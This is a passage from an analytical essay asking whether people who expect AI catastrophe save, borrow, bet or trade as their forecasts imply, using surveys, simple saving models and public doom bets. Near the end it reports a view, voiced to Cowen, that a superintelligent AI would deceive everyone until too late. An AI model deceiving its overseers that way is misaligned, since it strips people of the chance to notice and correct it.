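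Some people form an expectation only when asked for one, so it can't have guided what they did before. *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* (Andre, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,017 American households in which fewer than half had even a rough expectation about the stock market before being asked. The rest worked one out on the spot, including at least a third of those who had recently traded stocks or were planning to.

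The same economists asked 2,953 British households how they would divide an imaginary £10,000 between a stock fund and a savings bond. Those who expected a return one percentage point higher put an average of 0.82 points more in stocks, close to the Vanguard figure. The difference was 1.38 points among people who already had an expectation and 0.75 among those who had just formed one. Newly formed expectations were also easier to influence. Before answering, participants read an explanation of returns that used either 2% or 20% as its example. The higher example raised expectations by 4.9 points among people forming them for the first time and by 2.6 among the others.

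People who already have a view about the stock market are probably more interested in investing and may be better at turning a view into a decision, which could explain the difference better than their having thought about the matter beforehand. Even so, the finding adds an explanation that critics of AI worriers tend to leave out, which is that some people may have had no particular expectation before they were asked. Someone who says "20%" because an interviewer wanted a number isn't lying, and needn't have belief in belief either.

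This could explain some answers to surveys of AI researchers, but it is a poor excuse for people who have argued in public for years that AI may kill everyone. They clearly held that view before anyone asked about their pensions, so we should expect their conduct to match their words more closely.

Defaults can also hide what people expect. Andre and colleagues asked 2,063 people to each invest £100, with either 20% or 80% preselected in stocks at random. Ten of them would receive the proceeds. Even among people who already had an expectation about returns, the higher default raised the share in stocks by 15 percentage points. People put 1.38 points more in stocks for each extra point of return they expected, so their expected return would have to rise by about 11 points to have the same effect. A pension contribution that an employer chose may therefore reveal little about what the employee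 expects.

People who hold one belief often hold related beliefs that also affect what they do. In a model by Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), the effect of expected returns on the share people invest in stocks falls by 21% once the model accounts for the other beliefs that tend to accompany them. Similarly, someone who expects an AI catastrophe has a reason to save less, but may also expect to lose their job to AI first, which would be a reason to save more.

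### Fear of war and shorter lives

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans polled by Gallup said there was at least a 50% chance of a world war in the next ten years. By 1989 the proportion had fallen to 29%. Spread evenly, a 50% chance over ten years is an annual risk of 6.7%, several times what Hubinger's 10% implies for AI.

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod argued that a greater threat of nuclear war shortens the future people plan for, and so makes them less willing to put off spending. He tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for how much Americans save.

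National figures can't show whether the people who feared nuclear war were the ones saving less, so Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett studied individuals in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992), using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving rather than drawing down their savings, and less likely to have increased their saving or to be planning to. This held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Russett and Slemrod describe the result as broadly consistent with other evidence on saving over time and across countries.

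The finding supports the idea that people act on fears of catastrophe, but it can't show how strongly. It is a correlation among 431 people, and a statistically significant correlation can still be small. Something the survey didn't measure may make some people both fearful and bad at saving. The national figures have even more possible explanations, because countries and decades differ in many ways besides their fear of war.

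Nuclear war is also an imperfect stand-in for extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that even a full nuclear exchange would not necessarily kill everyone. People who expect to survive one have some reason to save, though perhaps not in the form of bank deposits.

Medical evidence comes closer to showing cause and effect, because a diagnosis can change how long people expect to live without first changing their temperament. Chow and colleagues summarise a 2013 study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey of Huntington's disease, an inherited disease that reduces life expectancy to about 60. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. College takes time and money now in return for better-paid work later, so it makes sense to skip it if you expect to have much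 less time to benefit.

Studies in Malawi found that people also respond to good news. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives there, people saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment, Ciancio and colleagues gave Malawians accurate information about life expectancy, which many had underestimated. Those who received it invested more in crops and livestock. This evidence is especially useful because the researchers changed only what people believed.

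Expecting extinction should reduce saving by more than expecting to die at 60, because someone who expects to die at 60 may still save for their children or for medical care, and extinction would remove both reasons. But a genetic test is much harder to doubt than an argument about superintelligence, and someone who half trusts their own p(doom) will probably act on only part of it.

### How large an effect to expect

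Individual cases are hard to judge even when the effect is as big as the one in the Huntington's study. Suppose 50 in 100 people finish college if they don't expect to die early (an invented figure), and 20 in 100 do if they sincerely expect to die early. Someone says they expect to die early, and a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that they mean it. After learning that the person finished college, the critic should lower that chance to about 29%.

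A p(doom) of 10% or 50% spread over decades should affect most people's finances much less than an exact calculation predicts. The average Vanguard investor adjusted their stock holdings between a ninth and a sixth as much as Merton's formula implies, or up to about 28% as much after the correction for noisy answers. These fractions are only a rough guide, because deciding how much to hold in stocks isn't the same as deciding how much to save. But if a critic calculates that someone with a certain p(doom) should save six percentage points less of their income, an ordinary person who sincerely held that belief might save only one or two points less. A rent increase or a new baby could easily hide that difference.

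It is reasonable to hold people who predict catastrophe for a living to a stricter standard, since they formed their expectations long ago and many sound confident. But the investors who came closest to the formula were those who paid attention to their portfolios, and a researcher can think about extinction all day without opening a pension statement. The stricter standard therefore fits best for decisions the person has clearly thought about, which usually include taking a job.

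People can't excuse unchanged behaviour by saying their belief should have only a small effect if they are nearly certain that catastrophe will come within the period a decision covers. The festival professor's belief should hardly have affected his willingness to wait four weeks for a cheque, but it should greatly reduce the value he places on a pension he can't touch for 20 years. If the risk stays constant, he gives himself a 1 in 10,000 chance of living to collect it. Camping's followers wouldn't give up $5 for money in June, and the chance they gave themselves of being able to spend that money, at most 1.4%, was far higher than his.

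## Saving for retirement

In a standard economic calculation, someone who believes there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone before they retire would cut their retirement saving by much less than critics who bring up pensions tend to assume. These critics tend to expect such a person to stop saving, or nearly stop. The calculation gives a cut that large only for someone who is close to certain of catastrophe or has other income to retire on.

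### What to save if you may not live to spend it

Take a woman who has $100 to divide between spending now and spending in retirement. Her savings earn no interest, and she has nothing else to retire on. If she is sure of surviving, she splits the money evenly, because an extra dollar does her most good in whichever period she has less. If she may not survive, a saved dollar is worth less to her, in proportion to her survival probability s. An extra dollar in either period is worth 1/(spending)^γ, where γ is her risk aversion. She should move money towards the present until a dollar does equal good in both places:

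1 / (spending now)^γ = s / (spending later)^γ

which rearranges to

spending later / spending now = s^(1/γ)

With a 50% chance of survival and a γ of 2, the ratio is 0.71. She saves $41 instead of $50, a cut of 17%. The table gives the cut for other values.

| Chance of surviving to use the money | Cut if γ = 1 | Cut if γ = 2 | Cut if γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 9% |
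| 25% | 60% | 33% | 17% |
| 10% | 82% | 52% | 28% |
| 1% | 98% | 82% | 52% |

Estimates of γ differ considerably between methods, so reading across a whole row is safer than relying on one column. If Evan Hubinger's figure of a 10% risk in a decade held for 30 years, the chance of survival would be 73%. In this model, someone facing those odds would save 8% less for retirement with a γ of 2, and 4% less with a γ of 4.

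It is rarely right to stop saving altogether, because the first dollars of a retirement pay for food and heating. If the woman has a 10% chance of survival, a dollar is worth saving only if it would do ten times as much good later as it does now. With a γ of 2, that is true whenever her planned retirement spending is less than about a third of what she spends today. She would reach that point long before she had cut her savings to zero. A commenter on *Rational retirement plans*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, argues similarly that short timelines justify saving less, but probably not nothing, because reaching retirement with no savings is so unpleasant.

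The argument is weaker for people who will have other income in retirement. Suppose the woman can count on a state pension worth $40. If she is sure to survive, she saves $30. At 50% survival with a γ of 2, she saves $18, a cut of 40% instead of 17%. Below a 16% chance of survival, she should save nothing. With a γ of 4, that threshold drops to about 2.6%. The festival professor puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 99%. By his forecast, he has a 1% chance of surviving one decade and, if the risk stays the same, a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving two, which is far below both thresholds. If he expects a state pension and is still paying into a private one, the critics are right that his saving doesn't fit his forecast.

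Some of the model's other simplifications matter less. If savings double in value by retirement, the 17% cut becomes about 20%. In the model, retirement also lasts as long as working life, so a person sure of surviving saves half their income. By the same reasoning, someone who would normally save 15% of their income would, with a 50% chance of surviving, save 11% if γ is 2 and 13% if γ is 4. A colleague or a spouse might not notice a cut of two to four percentage points.

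The equation treats extinction risk like a person's own risk of death, but people can partly make up for their own death by leaving money to their children. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), extinction risk always makes people more impatient, while having children can offset at least some of the impatience from their own mortality. Someone who saves mostly for their heirs should therefore react more strongly to a p(doom) of 10% than to a 10% chance that only they will die.

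Evidence suggests that people do save with their own survival in mind. Daminato and Gemmo (2025), in *Determinants and Life-Cycle Effects of Survival Ambiguity*, cite several studies in which people's beliefs about how long they will live have an important effect on how much they save. They also warn that most economic research assumes people hold precise probabilities, which may often be untrue. Someone whose p(doom) is "somewhere between 10% and 60%" can't rely on a single row of the table, and might reasonably leave their pension alone until they know more.

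### Saving in proportion

Denkenberger (2025) proposes a simpler rule in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. You estimate the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that irreversibly changes most of life and society, will *not* arrive before you plan to retire. If that chance is 40%, you save 40% as much as you otherwise would. Denkenberger offered the rule as a rough draft and a middle position between people who say you shouldn't save at all and people who say you should save more than usual.

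The rule differs from the model in two ways. First, it cuts saving by more. At a 50% chance that the money will be of use, the rule halves saving, which would suit the woman with $100 only if her γ were about 0.6. That is lower than any value in the table, and means that she doesn't much mind the risk of ending up poor. Denkenberger's initial calculations indicated that people who wanted to stay as confident of not running out of money might have to save somewhat more than the rule suggests. He thought the rule would do, because most of his readers were young enough to adjust later.

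The other difference is that the rule is based on the chance that transformative AI arrives, whether it goes badly or well. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that it arrives before they retire, and a 25% chance that it leads to catastrophe if it arrives. Their p(doom) is 20%. If catastrophe is the only thing that makes savings useless, they should save 94% of the usual amount under the model with a γ of 2. Under the rule, they would save 20%. Denkenberger reasons that if AI goes well, everyone may be so rich that savings don't matter then either. If he is right, there is only a 20% chance that the money will be useful, and under the model the person should save 62% of the usual amount, still about three times as much as under the rule.

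So a critic can't read the right pension contribution off a p(doom) without also asking what the person expects if everyone lives.

### If AI goes well, or partly well

Elon Musk, who expects AI to bring abundance, said on a podcast in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." He added, "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). The columnist Allison Schrager, who calls herself an AI optimist, replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that even AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. Whether or not he is right, Musk's advice shows that an empty pension account is poor evidence of belief in catastrophe in particular, because people who expect robots to provide everything also have a reason not to save.

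A future in between these two could make savings more valuable than usual. Suppose a man in mid-career expects to earn $100 in each of two periods. If he is sure of both, he has no need to save. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that AI takes his job in the second period and nothing replaces his pay, then with a γ of 2 he should save about $42. If he also thinks there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone before the second period, and still a 50% chance that he loses his job if it doesn't, he should save about $34. With these invented numbers, a man who gives even odds of extinction has good reason to save much more than a colleague who never thinks about AI.

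*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a further reason to save. In the model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and the income from that labour goes to households according to how much wealth they hold then. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more of it. Households expect this and compete for a larger share by saving. They start out saving about 80% of output, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, depending on whose forecast of AI's arrival is used, compared with about 3% without the competition. Because the households are identical, they all save the same amount and none ends up with a larger share.

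Maresca rightly calls the 80% extreme. If he keeps the enormous growth from AI but removes the competition for wealth, saving falls and is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, as households spend down what they own because they expect to be much richer later. The same belief about when AI will arrive can therefore greatly raise or lower saving, depending on who is assumed to end up owning the AI. Maresca leaves out extinction, which would give households a reason to save less in either case.

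*Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* doubts that cancelling a trip to Italy to put $7,500 into Nvidia would protect anyone. For that to help, power would have to become concentrated enough to shut billions of people out of a meaningful share of the future, but not so concentrated that the very rich could take the small investor's share too. Most readers could save six or seven figures at best before advanced AI arrives, which is little compared with the hundreds of billions that the richest people have. This is a fair objection to saving in the hope of owning part of a galaxy, but it applies less to the mid-career man who only wants to pay rent for some years after losing his job.

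How he invests his savings may also matter. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a household that fears AI will shrink its share of the economy can partly insure itself by owning AI stocks, which pay most in the futures where that happens. The stocks would pay nothing if everyone died, and even otherwise the insurance is incomplete because much of the ownership of AI companies isn't for sale to the public.

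### Preparing for a normal future

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Practical Advice for the Worried* in March 2023 for people who already expected disaster. His central claim is that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone who thinks doom is very likely and coming fairly soon. He recommends saving "most (but not all)" of what you otherwise would for retirement.

Part of his argument is the same as the model's, that a normal future could still happen. He also argues that bringing enjoyment forward has rapidly diminishing returns. In his view, living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, or perhaps a month, and then feels empty. Even people who expect doom within the decade have enough time left for debts and a neglected career to harm them. He adds that being prepared has immediate benefits, including less dread when problems loom, a family that isn't frightened about money, and less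 difficulty admitting you were wrong if that turns out to be the case.

These present benefits are the most original part of the argument, because a low chance of survival doesn't reduce them. A father who sleeps better because he has a pension gets that benefit this year, whatever happens in 2040. If he values that enough, he should save something however high his p(doom) is.

At a 90% chance of catastrophe before retirement, a γ of 4 cuts saving by 28%, which fits "most (but not all)", while a γ of 2 cuts it by about half, which doesn't. At 99% neither fits, and peace of mind would have to justify the rest of the saving. Mowshowitz also argues mainly against sprees and debt. Someone could stop paying into a pension and use the money to work fewer hours or support a campaign, without living wildly or feeling empty. He offers no evidence on how soon people stop enjoying life with a shorter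 horizon, and he grants that people differ. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease did change a major decision, finishing college much less often.

If Mowshowitz is right, critics can learn little about what people believe from what they do, since someone who expects catastrophe and takes his advice will behave much like anyone else. But this defense covers only people who are unsure. He agrees that when someone claims the world is definitely ending very soon, words alone prove little and it is fair to check whether they act on the claim. He objects to treating a person who says it *might* end, at some unknown date, as if they had made the stronger claim.

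There is also a practical reason to keep contributing. The standard American retirement account, the 401(k), is run through an employer and has tax advantages. Emptying it early costs a 10% penalty plus the tax due, but Mowshowitz thinks the tax advantages outweigh the penalty before very many years have passed. At ordinary tax rates this looks too optimistic. Suppose a worker pays 24% tax on income and 15% on investment gains, and her investments double in ten years. If she puts $100 of pay into the account and then withdraws everything early, she keeps $132. If she takes the $100 as pay and invests what remains after tax, she has about $141. At these rates the account stays behind until the money has grown eightfold.

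Still, she would lose only $9 if she needed the money early, and she would come out $11 ahead if she could wait until retirement age. Some employers add 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributes, and with that match even an early withdrawal would leave her with $198. She could then sensibly contribute even if she expected catastrophe in 15 years and planned to empty the account in ten. Denkenberger makes an exception to his rule for strong matching schemes, and critics should do the same before citing someone's 401(k) as evidence that they don't believe their own predictions.

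Jeff Kaufman (2024), in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, describes people who avoid retirement accounts and keep their savings where they can reach them because they expect the world to go either very well or very badly. Kaufman thinks this is often a bad decision, because the chance of wanting money in old age is large enough to plan for and the accounts are less restrictive than they sound. People who avoid these accounts can truthfully say "I don't save for retirement" while saving as much as ever in an ordinary investment account.

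### What people say they do

The best-known person who says he isn't saving for retirement because of AI is Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In August 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, reported that Soares didn't put money into his 401(k) because he didn't expect the world to be around. On a podcast in October 2026, Soares said he still had the 401(k) from his time at Google but hadn't contributed for a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Fortune). Asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he answered that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade".

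Soares's old 401(k) is weaker evidence of his beliefs than the headline suggests. He left Google in 2014, and people can't normally pay into a former employer's 401(k), so his contributions would have stopped whatever he believed. His broader statement that he does not save for retirement is more informative.

This fits his stated odds, and may go further than they require. A 50% risk per decade, continued for 30 years, leaves a 12.5% chance of survival. In the model, someone with no other retirement income would cut their saving by about half if γ is 2, and by about a quarter if γ is 4. With a γ of 2 and a state pension like the one in the earlier example, they would save nothing. Soares may also expect worse than the minimum he agreed to, since "more than 50%" could mean 55% or 95%. Or he may think his money does more good elsewhere. He said on the podcast that he does everything he can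 to prevent the catastrophe, which he doesn't regard as inevitable.

His decision not to save is some evidence that he expects what he predicts, but not strong evidence. Plenty of people save nothing for retirement, and no outsider has seen his accounts. He also leads an organisation that warns of extinction, so he has a reason to want to look consistent. The length of time counts in his favour, because by his account he stopped saving about a decade ago, well before the term p(doom) caught on outside the field and before many journalists would have asked about his pension.

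Wong presents the rationale he heard from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as similar, but Hendrycks gave a different reason. He expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still around. His main reason was automation, with catastrophe only as a qualification. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% could say the same thing if they expected machines to do all the work and everyone to share the proceeds. Hendrycks's remark therefore doesn't show that he, like Soares, is too sure of extinction to save.

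Less prominent people who expect transformative AI soon have made varied choices about retirement saving. In online discussions, one man says he opted out of workplace pension schemes, while another person still saves for retirement but spends more freely on quality of life. Several others keep paying into their pensions, and one suggests that people who work on reducing the risk can think of their pension as a performance bonus. One writer remembers an alignment researcher telling him at a party in 2022 that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. This account is second-hand and recalled from memory, but if it is accurate, it is stronger evidence than any one person's account, since a whole office is unlikely to save so little by coincidence.

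In November 2026, Annapurna asked readers of LessWrong, where many people expect superintelligence soon, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Neither of the first two to reply had stopped. One thought that if a permanent underclass was coming, people who knew it had no reason to save less. The other had become more careful with money, and argued that even people who put their chance of dying within two years at 80% should prepare to survive, because if they lived, they would have decades left to pay for.

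That reply roughly matches the model's recommendation, and its writer was reasoning about their own life, not answering a critic. The writer also says their behaviour has become more cautious, which makes the reply harder to dismiss as an excuse for an unchanged pension. But two replies can't show what most readers of the forum do, and people who had stopped saving might prefer not to announce it.

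### What surveys have measured

The closest thing to systematic evidence is about the fear of losing one's own job to AI, not the fear of catastrophe. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published two briefs on this fear in September 2026, based on a survey of about 1,300 heads of household run in December 2024 and again in December 2025. According to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey*, which summarizes both briefs, the share of workers with this worry rose from 5% to just over 10% over that year. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the year ahead rose from 11% to 21%.

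The second brief, the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, found that workers worried about AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect their saving rate to fall, after accounting for differences such as income and marital status. Economists usually expect people who fear losing their income to save more. The brief suggests that some worried workers may already have been short of money, or expected to be soon. The link with AI worry became slightly smaller and less certain after also accounting for whether people could still afford what they had bought the year before.

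The survey is weak evidence that fear of AI has greatly reduced Americans' savings. If 5% of workers became worried, and worry makes a person 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save less, the new worry would account for only about 0.4 points of the 10-point rise. The survey also asked about money that people planned to save "rather than invest or spend", so someone who moved their savings into a stock fund could count as saving less. And it asked what people expected to do, which may differ from what they did.

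People who expect to lose their job to AI have a reason to save more, while people who expect AI to kill them have a reason to save less. "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy," Soares said on the podcast. "I'm an AI kills all humans guy." A critic therefore can't use the briefs as evidence of how people like him behave.

No published survey appears to have asked the same people for their p(doom) and for how much they save. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* polled an audience before and after a lecture at Harvard. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The poll measured how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were, and whether they thought it should be a global priority. It did not include a question about pensions, though adding one would have been easy.

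An audience of 89 would have been too small to show much. At a p(doom) of 50%, someone who would otherwise save 15% of their income should save two to four percentage points less, and if savers adjust as little as the Vanguard investors, the actual difference might be one point. Saving rates also vary a lot for other reasons. If their standard deviation is ten points, researchers would need about 1,600 people with a high p(doom), and as many with a low one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. They would also have to ask about age, employer matching, expected job loss, and what each person thinks will happen to money if AI goes well.

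## Borrowing, betting and trading on the end of the world

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that if people who predict an AI catastrophe took their own view seriously, they would "obviously" borrow massively to enjoy their final years. He says he has never met one who claims to. Deliberately running up debts one doesn't expect to repay is much rarer than failing to save for retirement.

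Someone who expects the world to end before a loan falls due should expect to repay little of it. Suppose the festival professor, who sees a 99% chance of extinction in about ten years, borrowed $100,000 at 8% a year after inflation, with nothing to pay until the tenth year. He would then owe about $216,000, but he gives himself only a 1% chance of being alive to pay it, so his expected repayment is about $2,200. Most lenders want instalments from the start, but even with ten equal yearly payments, his expected repayment would be only about $25,000. He could spend the money on pleasure or give it to a campaign against AI. If he hasn't borrowed, his conduct is hard to reconcile with his forecast.

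Most forecasts make borrowing much less attractive. Someone who borrows $1 for a year at a real (after-inflation) interest rate of r repays 1 + r if no catastrophe happens, and the chance of that is 1 − h, where h is the annual risk. If they have no other reason to borrow, the loan is worth taking only when (1 − h)(1 + r) is less than 1, which means

r < h / (1 − h)

For the professor, the limit is an interest rate of 58% a year, so even borrowing on a credit card would make sense. For someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, the limit is 3.5%, which is low for an unsecured loan. For Evan Hubinger, who gives a 10% chance within a decade, it is about 1.1%, and hardly anyone will lend to him at that rate. The conclusion Caplan finds obvious therefore applies to people who think the end is both likely and close.

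Even a cheap loan wouldn't justify enormous debts for someone who may well survive. In the model used earlier for saving, a person with equal incomes now and later, a 50% chance of survival and a γ of 2 would borrow 17% of one period's income if the loan were interest-free. Caplan also relies on what people have told him, and anyone who borrowed without expecting to repay would have good reason to keep quiet.

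### Three bets in which the optimist pays first

The usual objection to betting on extinction is that a pessimist who wins can't collect. Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay at the start. The pessimist can use the money in the meantime, and pays back a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date.

Caplan made the first of these bets with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so he would win even if AI had taken permanent control.

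Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to doubt that reducing extinction risk was a good use of money, arranged a larger bet with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn thought AI as capable as people was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom, while Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction was one in ten million a year. Under the terms described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

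In April 2026, Caplan paid Colbourn $250 on the same terms he had given Yudkowsky. Colbourn will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

The economist Scott Sumner suggested in a comment on Caplan's 2017 announcement that, apart from the publicity, the bet was simply a loan, since the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. Financially he is right, so each bet has an implied interest rate. All three double the optimist's money, so the rate depends only on how long the pessimist keeps it. Over 13 years it is 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year after inflation, and over 3.7 years it is about 21%.

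The pessimist comes out ahead only if the chance of catastrophe is above 40%, assuming that, if sure of surviving, they would value $1 today the same as $1.05 in a year. At that rate, $1 today is worth the same to them as about $1.20 in 3.7 years. They have to repay $2, so the bet suits them only if their chance of having to repay is below 1.20 / 2, or 60%. Grilo did the same calculation from the other side of the bet. He assumed his investments would earn 5% a year after inflation, and concluded that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to get at least 60% of the repayment.

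| Bet | Paid first | Repaid if no catastrophe | Equivalent loan rate | Chance of catastrophe needed | Cost if catastrophe is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 6% | $6 |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 40% | €6,700 |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 21% | 40% | $170 |

The last two columns assume a 5% interest rate. The final column gives the loss, discounted to the date of the bet, that a pessimist should expect if they privately thought there was no chance of catastrophe, which is roughly the cost of faking the belief.

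Yudkowsky's bet is almost no evidence of what he expects, because someone paying 7% after inflation on other debts would welcome his terms even if they thought the world was perfectly safe. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky added in the comments that it did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he jokingly proposed using Caplan's winning streak by having him bet that the world would survive.

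Colbourn's first bet is more informative. In the discussion under Grilo's post, Colbourn gave humanity about even odds of surviving the next five years. If the risk is constant over that period, catastrophe by the repayment date is about 40% likely, which is the chance he needed to break even. Grilo understood Colbourn's median date for extinction to be just after January 2028, which would put the chance closer to 50% and give Colbourn a slight expected gain. Colbourn said he would have preferred a five-year deadline but made an exception to get the first bet of its kind agreed. The terms are about as harsh as someone with his stated beliefs could sensibly accept.

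The bet also has a date, would cost an insincere person thousands of euros, and would put off most people who expected no catastrophe. Its only shortcoming is that it was made in public. The 2026 bet adds little evidence, because a campaigner might well spend $170 on the publicity whatever he believed.

### Why so few people take these bets

Caplan notes that although Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples", nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan for nine years. Commenters under Grilo's post suggest several reasons why a sincere pessimist might not make the bet.

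One commenter claimed that the bet couldn't be good for Colbourn unless he planned to spend everything he had before repayment was due. If he was going to have €50,000 of savings left at the end of 2027 anyway, and the world ended then, an extra €10,000 would only have added to the money he never used. He could have given PauseAI €10,000 of his own instead. Another commenter pointed out that if Colbourn couldn't afford that, Grilo should have worried about whether he could find €20,000 less than four years later.

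Colbourn replied that he wanted the money to help prevent catastrophe, and that it was worth more than twice as much to PauseAI in 2024 as it would be in 2028. This is a reason to give early, but it doesn't explain why he needed Grilo's money. He gave a better answer to the objection when he said that he held start-up shares and cryptocurrency, which he expected to more than double in value if humanity survived. A person whose wealth is hard to sell, or consists mostly of wages they haven't earned yet, can be short of money now and still expect to repay later. Pessimists with plenty of accessible savings don't have this reason to take a doom bet, so they can turn one down without contradicting themselves.

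Several people also told Colbourn to get a cheaper loan. One suggested borrowing €10,000 from an ordinary lender and paying back about €15,000 four years later. If such a loan is available, it beats the bet at every p(doom), since extinction cancels both debts and the bet costs more than the loan if humanity survives. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose the collateral. Grilo thought that a pessimist with access to good loans should take them until the next one would cost as much as the bet, and then do both.

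Grilo's reply is correct for someone who wants as much money as possible before the end, but it also shows why refusing a bet is poor evidence. A salaried researcher can almost certainly borrow at less than 21%. Turning down Caplan's terms therefore doesn't settle whether they should take out ordinary loans, which depends on their annual risk and the rate they can get.

The optimist also risks not being repaid, because the more firmly a person expects the world to end, the less reason they have to keep money for repayment. One commenter thought it would be rational for such a person to spend everything and repair their reputation in the unlikely event that they survived. Colbourn, who put the chance of doom at about 60%, disagreed. He said that even at 90% he would object to destroying shared trust for short-term gain, because he blames that attitude for much of the danger from AI.

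Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental property if he lost, but he had trouble finding a guarantee that strangers would accept. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract with his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. Several people in the discussion wanted to bet against him, some for six-figure sums, so at least one pessimist was willing to bet far more than he managed to. Grilo went ahead partly because Colbourn's motive was altruistic, but still counted on only 90% of the bet's potential benefits.

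Colbourn said his main motive was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He would rather have bet against someone who thought the danger was nonsense, since a bet between two people who both took the risk seriously impressed fewer outsiders. A commenter complained that people who lose money on bets to publicise a cause make bets less useful for finding out what anyone believes. The complaint is fair, but the publicity would have cost a non-believer about €6,700, so the bet is still some evidence that Colbourn believes his own prediction.

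Bets are easier to interpret when the winner would be alive to spend the money. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that American income per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms, which favour MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%. His side would be collecting its winnings in a much richer world, where an extra dollar matters less, so it should want the chance to be somewhat higher than 20% before betting.

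### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect disaster should use financial markets. They could "short" shares, which means borrowing and selling them, then buying them back after the price falls. Or they could buy put options, which give the owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Puts with a fixed price far below the current share price are cheap because they pay only in a crash. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and investing the rest normally.

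The science journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, had given the standard reply. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so shorting would probably lose money. He also sees a real risk that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

Cowen answers that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of great alarm, well before anybody dies, when the owner could sell the puts. Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) suggests sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years that remain. A campaigner could put the profits to even better use, because the alarm might make the world ready to regulate AI.

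Whether the puts are worth buying depends on the person's forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $5,000 of puts pays $100,000 if the market crashes within the year, so they break even at a 5% chance of a crash. Suppose also that the chance of an ordinary crash is 4%, and that half of all AI catastrophes would follow a crash that left time to sell. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% annual risk would raise the total to 4.5%, so he would expect a small loss, though he might accept it for the insurance. The professor's 37% would raise the total to about 22%, so he should expect to get back more than four times what he paid. Once again, the challenge is a good one for the professor but not for most other people who give a p(doom).

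Some of Cowen's opponents say there would be no time to sell. At a conference in Berkeley, many insisted to him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a superintelligent AI would deceive everyone until it was too late. Cowen thinks this commits them to predicting that years of further evidence and argument won't persuade even a few more investors, since otherwise prices would fall at least partly beforehand. He asks why anyone should hold the view today if it will remain so unconvincing.

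The argument is a challenge for people who hope to persuade the public. If Yudkowsky's campaign for an international ban succeeded, shares in AI companies would presumably collapse, and anyone who owned puts on them would be rich in a world that still existed. But public fear of AI could grow without share prices falling if the systems that frightened people also made companies very profitable. An investor can believe both that AI may kill everyone in 2035 and that Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, will do very well in 2027.

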